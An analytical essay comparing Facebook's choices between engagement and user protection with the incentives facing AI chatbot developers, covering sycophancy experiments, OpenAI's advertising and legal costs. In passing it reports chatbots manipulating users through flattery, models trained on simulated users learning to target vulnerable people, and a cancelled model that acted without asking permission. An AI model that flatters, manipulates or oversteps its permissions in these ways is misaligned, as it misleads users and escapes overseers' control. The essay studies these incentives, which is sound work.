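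Platforms usually run launch tests for one or two weeks, so both protections could have looked like mistakes. But the Facebook result has a limit that matters for chatbots, because most of the difference came from two terms, one against clickbait and one against "ad farms", pages that exist mainly to show advertisements. Somebody who clicks on a misleading headline is disappointed within seconds, and after enough disappointments may stop opening the app. A false story that the reader enjoys and believes doesn't disappoint in this way. The experiment is therefore good evidence that removing what users come to dislike helps engagement in the long run, but much weaker evidence about harms they don't notice or that fall on other people.

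*Algorithms and Online News* (Chiou and Tucker, 2025) provides similar evidence from a comparison of Facebook and Twitter. After Facebook demoted engagement bait, the number of users logging off fell relative to Twitter. People tire of engagement bait too. The comparison accounts for changes that affected both sites, but another change only at Facebook could also explain the result.

A patient company might still predict engagement. Several platforms told the workshop that people with roughly chronological feeds used the platforms much less, and that the difference lasted for months or years. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38 per cent fewer tweets a day. Cunningham and colleagues recommend adding other signals to engagement, partly because many participants had found that posts with high predicted engagement tended to be lower quality.

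### Autoplay and the angry reaction

When a company protects users, some engagement disappears because it never reflected much interest. A Facebook researcher turned off video autoplay, hoping that people would post more of their own material. According to Cameron and colleagues, the researcher found that a significant amount of video watch time in the feed came from autoplay. If a video starts by itself while someone is looking for news of a friend, the software records watch time even though the person didn't choose to watch.

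The published summary doesn't state whether the expected losses in meaningful social interactions (MSI) and longer sessions would have lasted. NBC News offers a rough comparison. It switched off autoplay after 18 months, and the number of videos started each month fell by about 45 per cent from 100 million. Within a year the number had recovered to 97 million and then 110 million, according to Digiday's *Why NBC News resists the temptation of autoplay video*. An assessment in the first month would have shown only the loss. NBC had no comparison group, so a busier news season or a growing audience could account for the recovery.

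Removing the angry reaction's points didn't reduce users' activity even in the short run, and Merrill and Oremus concluded that there had been no trade-off. One likely reason is that Facebook had misread the signal. Zuckerberg once encouraged users, in a public reply, to click angry on things they disliked, but the ranking software made the feeds of those who did so worse by showing them more of the same. Angry clicks were also rare, so this case is weak evidence of how much engagement would fall if a company gave up a signal as common as comments, or a chatbot's warmth.

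### What happened when Facebook switched off ranking

*Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) first described a February 2018 test in which a Facebook researcher almost completely turned off ranking for 0.05 per cent of users. These users hid 50 per cent more posts and saw twice as many posts from public pages they didn't follow. Their likes, comments and similar engagement fell significantly, but they scrolled further and saw more advertisements, so Facebook earned more money from them.

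The researcher offered two explanations, both of which imply that revenue rose because the product got worse. People may have kept scrolling out of frustration because they couldn't find anything good, or a duller feed may have given them fewer reasons to click away to a profile or page.

Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* treats the result as a problem for Haugen's claim that profit decides almost everything at Facebook, since the company kept the ranking that earned it less. It also concedes that annoyed users might have left eventually, and some evidence suggests they were starting to. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 Facebook test of a semi-chronological feed, probably the same test, in which time spent was down 3 per cent after ten days and still falling when the test ended. People could have scrolled longer in the feed while spending less time on Facebook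 overall.

Facebook turned down extra short-term advertising revenue, most likely because its other metrics pointed to trouble ahead. This helps explain why it was less willing to give up short-term gains to reduce harm. Managers could see from falling engagement that they should not chase advertising views, but they had no equally trusted metric to show them the risks of chasing engagement.

### Do people want what they engage with?

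A company that wants to please its users in the long run could ask them what they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. Participants read these and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed, mixed in random order, and said for each tweet whether they wanted to see more like it.

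Readers liked the ranked tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, and liked the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. The ranked tweets left them angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations, and also a little happier, by 0.12. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had found that the same kind of ranking made people spend more time on the site.

The researchers also reordered the roughly 20 tweets by each person's own answers. The new lists contained less anger and partisan hostility, mainly because they left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. A user can sincerely ask for something that is bad for a wider group, and a chatbot user may sincerely ask for agreement.

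The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They judged their feeds at a single point in time, so the study can't show whether people who disliked the ranked political tweets eventually left Twitter.

### Does flattery drive people away?

If flattery works like clickbait, chatbot users will get tired of it, and a patient developer will remove it. But users will get tired of flattery only if they notice it or suffer consequences that they connect to it.

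*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants talked to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. People who got the sycophantic version became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In a separate test, 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than humans did.

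This weakens the argument that protecting users sustains engagement in the long run, because the people whose judgement suffered were the ones who trusted the chatbot more. But people who say straight after a conversation that they would return may not actually do so. Someone who follows bad advice and loses a friend may stop using the chatbot some months later. They may instead blame the friend, especially if the chatbot agrees.

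Evidence from real users over longer periods is mixed. In Chai's 30-day test, the reward that lengthened conversations most was the worst of three at bringing people back, so a company willing to wait a month would have chosen a different reward. But all three did better than no reward on both measures, and the test didn't measure whether users were better off. Users in OpenAI's A/B test of a flattering GPT-4o update, since withdrawn, were more likely to return, but complaints began as soon as OpenAI released it to everyone. Such blatant flattery can embarrass a company within days. A developer might respond by removing the flattery or by making it less obvious.

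Among heavy users, protecting people could reduce engagement even in the long run. In the month-long study by OpenAI and MIT, participants who used ChatGPT most had worse outcomes on average. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but not to different amounts of use. Lonely people may have chosen to talk more, talking more may have made people lonelier, or both. If both are true, the harm itself brings people back, and measuring over a longer period will only make the engagement figures look better. To find out, researchers would have to randomly vary how much people use ChatGPT, for example by giving half the participants reminders to take a break and checking how everyone was doing several months later.

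Severe harms can also be too rare to affect total use. If every ChatGPT user with possible signs of psychosis or mania left for good, the loss would be hard to see in OpenAI's usage figures, even in the long run.

### Why two weeks can mislead in either direction

A short test can overstate the benefit of a new personality or voice, which may attract people simply because it is new. It can also overstate how much engagement a protection loses, because people who are used to one version often dislike a change. Some of the anger about GPT-5 may have come from this dislike, and YouTube might have abandoned its demotion of trashy videos if it had looked only at the first three weeks.

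Users' trust in a chatbot can take a long time to change. A user may have to act on several wrong answers before relying on the chatbot less, and until then those conversations count as successful. Facebook users with fewer protections were still more active after a month, but that advantage disappeared at some point in the following 23 months.

Habit is harder to deal with, because even in a long experiment it can look like satisfaction. In a 2015 talk reported by Asharq Al-Awsat, Alex Schultz, who worked on Facebook's growth, called retention "the most important thing for growth". He said that when people tried to leave, the company got their friends to send them friend requests so that it could notify them and draw them back. A former product manager told BuzzFeed News that another team knew its notifications annoyed the owners of business pages, but kept sending them about anything at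 all because a single sign-in counted an owner as active for the month. The former manager also recalled a senior official being alarmed that people were opening the app 12 times a day instead of 14, and thought that everyone who had cut back was happy about it and only Facebook was unhappy.

That last remark is a guess, but an experiment gives it some support. Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks, and those people used it much less once they were free to return. Apparently they had used it so much before partly because they had never taken a break.

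Default settings similarly affect what people seem to prefer. Cunningham and colleagues quote a Meta document from a court case, which reports that only 0.72 per cent of people chose to hide like counts when they had to turn the feature on, but 35 per cent left the counts hidden when Meta hid them by default. From the first figure alone, it would seem that almost nobody wanted the feature.

### Measurements that could settle it

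To separate these explanations, a company needs a holdback, a randomly chosen group that keeps the old version for six months, a year or longer after everyone else gets the new one. It also needs to ask both groups later how things turned out. Suppose a warmer chatbot raises use in its first two weeks. Different explanations predict different results a year later:

| Why use rose at first | Use after a year, compared with the holdback | Answers to later surveys |
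|---|---|---|
| Novelty | About the same | About the same |
| Flattery that costs trust | Lower | Less trust, more regret about advice taken |
| Habit | Still higher | More people wish they used it less |
| Real benefit | Still higher | More people say it helped |

A company can't tell the last two rows apart by usage figures alone. It could ask users what they prefer, as Milli and colleagues did, or pay some users to stop for a month and see how many came back. If most returned and said they had missed the help, that would be evidence of a real benefit. If many didn't return, their earlier use was probably habit.

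The survey questions have to be specific. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between users with the new MSI ranking and users who had been kept off it for six months. Ranking changes usually move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, a company needs about 6,300 respondents in each group, and for 0.01 it needs about 157,000. One platform told the workshop that "a narrow scope works", because companies can measurably reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but find it hard to raise well-being in general. If someone talks to a chatbot about a quarrel, the developer could ask a month later whether they followed the advice and were glad they did.

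Wording also affects survey answers. Several participants said people nearly always give four or five on a five-point scale, which is presumably why YouTube once offered a scale running from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Because few users answer surveys, platforms train models to predict the answers. One platform said its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with users' actual answers. Even so, Facebook cut views of misinformation by 12 per cent in a 15-day test by ranking political posts partly on whether users would find them worth their time.

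Holdbacks also raise an ethical problem, because some users have to go without the protection. In one of Facebook's experiments, the unprotected users saw more misinformation and more "sexual/shocking" content, according to Merrill and Oremus. Meta exempts a small amount of rule-breaking content from immediate enforcement, and defends this as standard testing that helps it measure whether its safety work is effective. It would be hard to defend keeping vulnerable people for a year on a chatbot known to encourage delusions. A developer could avoid this by comparing two versions that both pass its safety tests, or by giving a new protection to a random group first and to everyone else later.

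AI developers have published little of this kind. Meta tested its characters for seven days at a time, and Chai's longest reported test lasted 30 days. OpenAI's study with MIT surveyed people over a month, but it compared ways of talking to ChatGPT rather than more and less flattering chatbots. None of these accounts describes a year-long holdback or a survey asking people months later whether a chatbot's advice turned out well. One obstacle to a long holdback is that developers replace their models every few months, and a group kept on an old model would also miss the new model's better coding and mathematics. Developers could avoid this by giving everyone the new model and holding back only the change in tone, for instance through the system prompt.

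Meta already has experience with longer tests on its feed. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, written by outside researchers who have worked with Meta employees for two years, describes a test in which Facebook's ranking responds to participants' direct feedback over several months. Volunteers may differ from other users, but a chatbot developer could run the same kind of test. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily find 6,300 people for each group.

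## Where does the comparison break down?

Facebook's managers were protecting a business that earned nearly all its money from advertising. Its users came to see posts by people they knew, and they couldn't easily take those people to another site. AI developers sell a different kind of product and mostly earn their money in other ways. Some of these differences make a company less likely to reject a protection on the grounds that people would use the product less, and others make it more likely to do so.

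### What businesses and consumers pay for

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times its level a year earlier, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI still made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million.

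OpenAI's revenue now comes about equally from businesses and consumers. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, gave this split in November, according to the Chinese news report *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026). She said business revenue had doubled from the previous quarter and consumer revenue had grown by 20 per cent. Those rates fit the quarterly totals. The second quarter's $6.7 billion would have been about $2.45 billion from businesses and $4.25 billion from consumers, and the third quarter's revenue about $4.9 billion and $5.1 billion.

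OpenAI's revenue has shifted quickly from consumers to businesses. Consumers supplied about 60 per cent of it at the start of 2026, according to IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. Friar told shareholders in August that businesses already supplied most of the revenue, which doesn't quite match what she said in November.

Businesses would probably account for a larger share of OpenAI's revenue under Anthropic's accounting method. If a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). Under Anthropic's method, OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a year) was about $70 billion in September, compared with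 $50 billion under its own. If the extra $20 billion came entirely from business customers, they would supply nearly two-thirds of the total.

Companies that connect a model to their own software usually pay for the amount they use. In principle, this ties revenue to usage even more closely than advertising does, but these customers see the bill. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the model had cut customers' cost per task by 40 per cent compared with the previous version. A company that hoped to profit by prolonging each task would be unlikely to promote that reduction. Anthropic also counts 11,900 customers above $100,000, and customers that large can test several models on their own work before choosing one.

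Selling to businesses therefore makes the Facebook pattern less likely, unless the business customer is itself selling engagement. OpenAI, for example, earned money from people's attachment to artificial companions through its customer Replika before it had a chatbot of its own.

### When an extra message costs more than it earns

Facebook can show a user one more post for almost nothing, but a chatbot developer has to run a large model for every message. OpenAI lets free users avoid ads if they accept fewer messages a day, according to *การทดสอบโฆษณาใน ChatGPT* (2026), the Thai-language page for its first advertising test. The company would have no reason to ask for that if messages cost nothing.

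Suppose a reply costs half a cent to produce. ChatGPT's cheapest subscription, Go, costs $8 a month in the United States. A subscriber who sends 20 messages a day costs OpenAI $3 a month, leaving $5. One who sends 60 a day costs $9, so OpenAI loses a dollar. Now suppose a free user sees an ad under one reply in 20, and each ad earns five cents. The average reply brings in a quarter of a cent, half of what it costs. OpenAI would lose money on every extra message from that user until ads earned ten cents each or replies cost half as much.

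These figures are invented, but they show that the incentive can reverse without anyone at the company deciding to reverse it. As computing gets cheaper and advertisers pay more, long conversations that used to lose money become profitable.

A subscription company also has a reason to care about usage, because people cancel subscriptions they don't use. It wants customers to return often, even if it would prefer short visits. In the terms Meta used for its AI characters, it wants breadth more than depth. Free users' usage matters too, because someone who keeps reaching the daily limit may upgrade. According to 孙, only about 8.5 per cent of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pay.

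Investors add to the pressure on OpenAI, which spends more than twice what it earns. Axios noted in early 2026 that reports of slower growth in ChatGPT's user numbers had alarmed investors. A drop in daily use can therefore hurt the company even when the lost conversations would have cost it money.

Subscriptions change the kind of engagement a company wants, but the conflict between engagement and integrity remains. OpenAI let good usage figures outweigh its testers' doubts about GPT-4o in April 2025, nine months before it announced any advertising.

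### What OpenAI promised about advertising

In October 2024 Sam Altman called advertising in chatbots "uniquely unsettling" and "a last resort for us as a business model", according to Axios. Fifteen months later the company announced that it would test ads. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), signed by Fidji Simo, sets out five principles:

- **Mission alignment:** advertising supports the company's mission and wider access to AI.
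- **Answer independence:** ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI labels them and keeps them separate.
- **Conversation privacy:** advertisers can't see conversations, and OpenAI never sells them users' data.
- **Choice and control:** users can turn off personalisation, and there will always be a way to avoid ads.
- **Long-term value:** OpenAI does not "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and puts trust and user experience before revenue.

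OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026 with adults in the United States who used the free version or the Go plan. It said it would show no ads to anyone it believed to be under 18, and none near discussions of health, mental health or politics. Facebook, by contrast, could sell space in News Feed beside an angry quarrel as easily as beside a holiday photo. If a user talks to ChatGPT about despair for an hour, OpenAI pays for the computing and earns nothing from ads.

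The exclusion is less complete than it looks, because OpenAI also uses past chats to choose ads. Somebody who confides in ChatGPT every night may see no ads in those chats but will see some when they ask about holidays. OpenAI could also keep its promise about time spent and still repeat the mistake it made with the flattering GPT-4o, because the promise doesn't cover how often people return, the measure on which that model did well.

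### Zoë Hitzig's argument

In her essay on leaving OpenAI, reprinted by DT Next, Hitzig accepts that advertising isn't immoral and that AI is expensive to run. She expects the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but worries that later versions won't, because the company is building a business with "strong incentives to override its own rules".

Hitzig cites Facebook as evidence. It promised early on that users would control their data and vote on policy changes, but later abolished the votes. It also advertised privacy changes as giving people more control, but the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, found that they had made private information public. She blames gradual pressure from an advertising model that rewarded engagement. She thinks the danger is greater with ChatGPT because people have told it about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs about God,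 partly because they thought it had no hidden agenda.

Facebook's broken promises don't prove that OpenAI will break its own. But Hitzig's argument doesn't require OpenAI's managers to be dishonest now. To keep the original promise, someone has to turn down a slightly more profitable version of the ads each year, and the people who wrote the promise may have left. Axios expected something similar but used Google as its example. Over two decades, Google changed from a start-up that distrusted advertising into the world's largest advertising company, and at no single moment would most users have said it had gone too far.

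OpenAI has responded to the worry mostly by restating its principles and reporting early results. On 26 March, it said the test had produced "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that users rarely dismissed the ads. That is mildly reassuring about the first version, which Hitzig had expected to be harmless. But OpenAI didn't explain what the trust metrics were, and six and a half weeks is a short time for users to lose trust. The result also has little bearing on her prediction about what OpenAI would do once it depended on ad revenue.

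Hitzig proposed three remedies. Companies that use AI to replace paid labour could pay a surcharge to subsidise free access. An independent board that includes representatives of users could make binding decisions about how conversations are used for advertising. Or a trust or cooperative could control users' data, as the Swiss cooperative MIDATA does for its members' health records. OpenAI's growing business revenue could subsidise free access as the surcharge would, but nothing obliges the company to spend it on keeping free users away from ads.

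### How the advertising has grown

OpenAI announced in March that it would expand ChatGPT ads to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in May that it would add five more countries, including Britain and Brazil. By the end of August, ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and businesses in many regions could buy them directly. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers passed 100,000 in October, up from 20,000 in late August.

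According to the latest figures from Friar, reported in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), advertising revenue was running at $2 billion a year before the holiday shopping season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November. The higher figure may fall again in January. With annualised revenue of about $50 billion, OpenAI got around 4 per cent of its income from advertising before the holidays and 6 per cent at the peak, compared with 98 per cent at Meta.

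*Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth* (Battelle, 2026), a post by a writer who chronicled Google's rise, concludes that OpenAI's story differs from theirs, although the company clearly hopes to repeat their success. OpenAI's ad business has a lot of room to grow. At $2 billion a year, ChatGPT's ads earn less than $2 a year for each weekly user who doesn't pay, while Meta earns nearly $70 a year for each person who uses one of its apps on a given day. The comparison is unfair to OpenAI, which shows no ads in some countries and counts users by the week, but even a quarter of Meta's figure for each non-paying user would bring in about $19 billion a year.

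OpenAI also has a stronger reason to want that money than it did in February. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the company's total annualised revenue was no higher at the end of November than two months earlier, and that its results for the quarter were running nearly 20 per cent below its own projections. Advertising was growing fast over the same period.

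OpenAI's method for choosing ads has become more elaborate. In February it said that if several advertisers matched a conversation, the most relevant would appear first. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a system that interprets what the user wants over several messages and then runs an auction, which normally gives some weight to what an advertiser will pay. None of this breaks the five principles, and the announcements since February have been about scale and selling methods, not about putting ads inside answers.

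The software that picks ChatGPT's ads runs separately from the software that writes its replies, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains. They are separated so that a fault in the advertising system can't delay an answer. The separation also makes it harder for an advertiser to influence a particular reply. But managers could still release one candidate model over another because it brought in more advertising revenue in an A/B test. Advertising would then have influenced which model writes the replies, even though each reply was written independently of the ads beside it.

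Outsiders can check some of the promises. Anyone can see whether ads are labeled, and testers can ask about depression and see whether an ad appears. Testers can also compare answers to the same questions from a free account with ads and an account without them, but this would miss any influence advertising had on the choice of model for everybody, because both accounts would show it. The promise about time spent is the hardest to check because the evidence is on OpenAI's internal dashboards.

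OpenAI depends less on advertising than Facebook does, though this difference is disappearing. Advertising revenue is still too small to explain most of OpenAI's decisions, but as it grows, OpenAI becomes more likely to favor engagement over integrity, as Facebook did.

### A private conversation instead of a shared feed

Publishers and political parties, including one in Poland, never saw Facebook's 2018 ranking formula, but they learned which posts did well under it and made more of them. A chatbot generates its own replies, so a change in its training can't make thousands of outside authors write nastier ones.

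In a chatbot, the model adapts to the formula, as publishers did on Facebook. Publishers needed months of trial and error to discover that anger drew comments. Reinforcement learning automates this kind of search, and Meta's assistant learned through it to say goodbye because users responded to farewells with hearts. The developer controls the whole process and could correct it without negotiating with publishers. The mechanism therefore works faster and is easier to fix, but it is no less likely to start.

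A bad reply from a chatbot also reaches only one person, whereas a false post on Facebook could spread through reshares. The reply can still hurt others, for instance by persuading the user that they were right in a quarrel and needn't apologise. But most of the effect stays with the user, so an ordinary A/B test is much more useful for chatbots. Facebook's tests missed the damage to politics because both groups saw the nastier posts. If only one group of chatbot users gets a flattering model, the two groups should give different answers when asked later how their decisions turned out.

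A chatbot developer can also see more of the harm than Facebook could. Nobody at Facebook could watch a feud develop between two neighbours who had stopped speaking, but OpenAI has the whole conversation in which a man becomes convinced that he lives in a simulation, although reading it raises questions of privacy. This should make the Facebook pattern less likely if the company looks for such harm, but OpenAI wasn't looking for that kind of distress until 2025.

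Chatbot conversations are more intimate than Facebook posts, which can make them more dangerous. If someone posts a delusion on Facebook, a cousin may object in the comments or call them. A chatbot user may hear from no one else for weeks. The chatbot answers at any hour, remembers personal details and tailors its replies to the user, whereas News Feed could only choose among things other people had written. The models that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users learned to single out the vulnerable ones.

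If the people most at risk are also among the heaviest users, a company that tracks usage has a reason to resist protecting them. Resisting is easier because chatbot conversations are private, so fewer outsiders see what goes wrong. BuzzFeed's chief executive could complain about a Facebook post that anyone could read, but a chatbot that harms someone leaves no public post to point to.

### Changing a number and retraining a model

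Facebook stopped rewarding angry reactions by setting one weight in its ranking formula to zero. A language model has no comparable setting for flattery, so developers have to retrain it or give it new instructions. Either can change behavior they meant to leave alone. For example, training models to be warmer also made them less accurate.

A new chatbot model also combines several changes in one release, whereas Facebook could test a content demotion on its own and measure its effect on sessions. A release may include better mathematics, fewer refusals and a more flattering manner, so blocking it for the flattery also delays the better mathematics. For this reason, OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o with the March version, although that one flattered people too. Bundling makes the Facebook pattern more likely, since the company has to give up more than engagement to protect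 users. Developers can partly separate these changes by adjusting the model's tone through the system prompt.

Facebook's control over its own product was imprecise. For years, its engineers applied demotions to posts whose scores were so high that the demotions had no effect. An AI developer has one clear advantage, because it can often build a good test of the problem it wants to fix. Facebook had to recognise false posts by strangers in dozens of languages, and its detectors were often poor. A chatbot developer can count how often a model agrees with users who are wrong, then train the model on similar questions and reward it for disagreeing politely.

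The results so far suggest that this works. OpenAI's work with clinicians greatly reduced bad responses to people in distress, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that memory barely increased sycophancy in some models. A Facebook executive could plausibly say that a fix would affect too many innocent posts, but that excuse is less plausible for a chatbot executive.

Developers can also publish the behaviour they are aiming for. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, includes a rule against sycophancy. Facebook's staff had weights and goal metrics, but the public saw them only after a leak. A written rule also helps inside the company. The testers who disliked the April 2025 model could say only that it felt off, but with a rule against flattery and a test for it, they could have said that the model failed.

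Rules can permit harm, as Meta's internal rules did when they allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, until a reporter asked about them. But direct training and published rules together make it less likely that chatbot companies will choose engagement over integrity as Facebook did. Companies can't refuse a fix on technical grounds, so any commercial reasons for refusing are easier to see.

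### Anyone can test a chatbot

Outsiders needed a whistleblower to learn how Facebook scored a comment, but they can gather a good deal of evidence about chatbots on their own. Cheng and colleagues tested leading models for sycophancy, and Common Sense Media found faults in ChatGPT for Teens, both without confidential information. Rivals can run the same tests and advertise the results. A developer that lets sycophancy rise is therefore more likely to be caught than Facebook was.

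Short tests are better at catching blatant faults than faults that develop slowly. A researcher can send a chatbot a thousand questions from a new account in an afternoon, but delusions may develop over months of conversation with a chatbot that remembers the user. Companies also try several versions on different users at once, so a tester may not have the version causing problems.

Outsiders also can't see why a model behaves as it does. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* points out that users can't audit whether OpenAI has subtly adjusted ChatGPT's answers to favour a product, because they have no access to its training data or fine-tuning. It also doubts that a model can reliably tell which of billions of personal questions are sensitive. Testers might show that a chatbot flatters people without learning that managers had rejected a less flattering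 version. Evidence of such decisions still depends on leaks, lawsuits or disclosure rules.

Public comparisons can also reward the wrong thing. While a benchmark for sycophancy would discourage developers from building chatbots that flatter, LM Arena ranks chatbots by users' votes, so it rewards agreement when voters favour it and may encourage flattery.

### Leaving a chatbot is easier than leaving friends

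Leaving ChatGPT is easier than leaving Facebook was in 2018, because a user can ask a rival chatbot the same question, while someone who left Facebook lost a place where friends and relatives posted. Business customers also seem to switch quickly. OpenAI fell behind Anthropic in quarterly revenue for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, then regained momentum with new models and aggressive price cuts, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

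Competition will punish a company that treats users badly if they notice. A chatbot that invents facts about someone's tax return may lose that customer within a week. But people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, and if users like being flattered, they can easily switch to the chatbot that flatters them most. OpenAI's managers worried about this after they released GPT-5.

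Facebook could probably have launched a protection that reduced sessions by 0.2 per cent without driving anyone to a rival, because people couldn't easily take their friends elsewhere. Chatbot users can switch more easily, so an AI developer has less room to accept such a loss. This makes developers less likely to repeat Facebook's choice of engagement over integrity when a harm annoys users, but more likely to repeat it when the harm pleases them.

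Memory may make switching harder. A chatbot that has stored two years of somebody's health worries and family history is more useful to that person than a rival without that information. OpenAI already advertises extra memory as a feature of its Go plan. Users can ask a chatbot to list what it remembers and give the list to a competitor, whereas Facebook users could not move their friends to another network this way. An attachment to a particular chatbot's personality is harder to transfer, as the protests against the retirement of GPT-4o showed.

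### Which developers resemble Facebook most

The differences apply unevenly, because "AI developer" includes companies with very different customers.

| Type of developer | What more use does for the company | Resemblance to Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Companion apps, such as Chai and Meta's AI characters | Conversation is the product, so more use is the goal | Strong |
| Assistants with advertising, such as free ChatGPT | Return visits bring chances to show ads and sell subscriptions; long chats cost money | Moderate and growing |
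| Assistants that live on subscriptions | Regular use prevents cancellations; heavy use costs money | Moderate |
| Firms selling mainly to businesses, such as Anthropic | Customers pay for more use but compare cost and results | Weak |

The comparison with Facebook fits companion apps best. Their users come for the conversation itself, so the time they spend can't be weighed against a finished task, such as a tax return or a working program. Meta's AI characters are the closest match, since the company openly tuned them for engagement and depends on advertising revenue. Even there the comparison has limits, because Meta accepted less use when it suspended teenagers' access to the characters.

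Assistants with advertising come next. Most people use ChatGPT to get something done and would be annoyed if it wasted their time. But the same chatbot serves people who want company, and OpenAI can't easily train it for one group without affecting the other. OpenAI belongs in three rows of the table. Its business customers may help keep the models it sells to everyone from flattering users, since a programmer who pays for correct code has little use for praise. But they may equally persuade managers that consumers need a different, friendlier version.

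Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, says Anthropic has dominated sales of AI to enterprises. Hitzig notes that Anthropic has also said it will never run ads on Claude, but adds that Claude has only a small fraction of ChatGPT's users. Anthropic states in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, that as a public benefit corporation it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of its directors.

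These arrangements give directors a legal basis for accepting a loss but don't specify when they should, and nobody has yet seen how they work at a listed company under pressure from shareholders. Facebook's directors never had a duty of this kind, though Zuckerberg had enough control to accept losses if he wanted to. Anthropic's sources of revenue probably protect users from a chatbot designed to make them attached to it more reliably than its corporate structure does, because most of that revenue doesn't depend on anyone feeling attached to Claude.

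A company that sells AI to businesses can still face a similar conflict, with completed tasks as the metric instead of engagement. Its customers want agents that finish tasks, and an agent that stops to ask permission finishes fewer per hour. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it acted without asking permission, which a manager who tracked only completed tasks might have seen as a strength.

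## Do lawsuits and disclosure change the incentive?

When users like being flattered, competition gives a company little reason to stop flattering them. A lawsuit can give it a reason by making it pay for harm that its usage figures don't show. A lawsuit can also reveal records of how managers made a decision. The effect of a threatened lawsuit on the next launch depends on how much the company expects to pay, how likely it is to lose and how long the case will take.

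### A launch decision with the legal cost included

Suppose, using invented figures, that a more flattering version of a chatbot would earn its developer an extra $100 million of profit a year for three years, until a new model replaces it. The developer's lawyers think there is a 30 per cent chance that the company will one day have to pay $1 billion for the harm this version does. The expected legal cost is therefore $300 million, the same as the extra profit over the three years.

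The profit arrives sooner than the bill, though. If the company can earn 10 per cent a year on its money, it needs only $100 million today to pay $110 million next year, and far less than that to pay the same sum in eight years. At today's value, in millions of dollars, the decision looks like this:

| When the company pays | Extra profit | Expected legal cost | Net gain from launching |
|---|---|---|---|
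| After two years | 249 | 248 | 1 |
| After eight years | 249 | 140 | 109 |
| In ten yearly instalments, starting after eight years | 249 | 95 | 154 |

With an eight-year wait and the same odds, the payment would have to be about $1.8 billion before the launch stopped being worthwhile.

The people deciding may give the legal cost even less weight than this. Facebook's product teams worked to six-month goals, and over six months the flattering version would show $50 million of extra profit and no legal cost. Lawsuits also tend to concern a whole product, so if a company has already released several flattering versions, one more might raise its chance of paying only from 30 to 31 per cent. That increase adds less than $5 million to the expected legal cost in today's money, while all the profit from the new version counts in its favour.

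Awards to individuals are small for companies of this size. A hundred verdicts the size of the $6 million one in Los Angeles would cost OpenAI less than six days of its third-quarter revenue. Claims by states are a bigger threat, because penalties can apply to each violation and a court can order a company to change its product.

### What Meta agreed to do for teenagers

Meta settled with the states on 26 August 2026, less than ten days after the trial in Oakland began and more than eight and a half years after it announced the new News Feed ranking. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta agreed with 52 attorneys general to pay up to $17.1 billion, of which $12 billion is guaranteed. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's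 *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

Meta will pay in annual instalments over ten years. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) puts the unconditional part at about $12.7 billion. Equal instalments of that would be about $1.27 billion a year, which is less than two days of Meta's current revenue. But Meta also expected to record a legal expense of about $10 billion in a single quarter. Its operating profit for that quarter fell by 37 per cent even though revenue rose, and investors and directors notice a drop of that size.

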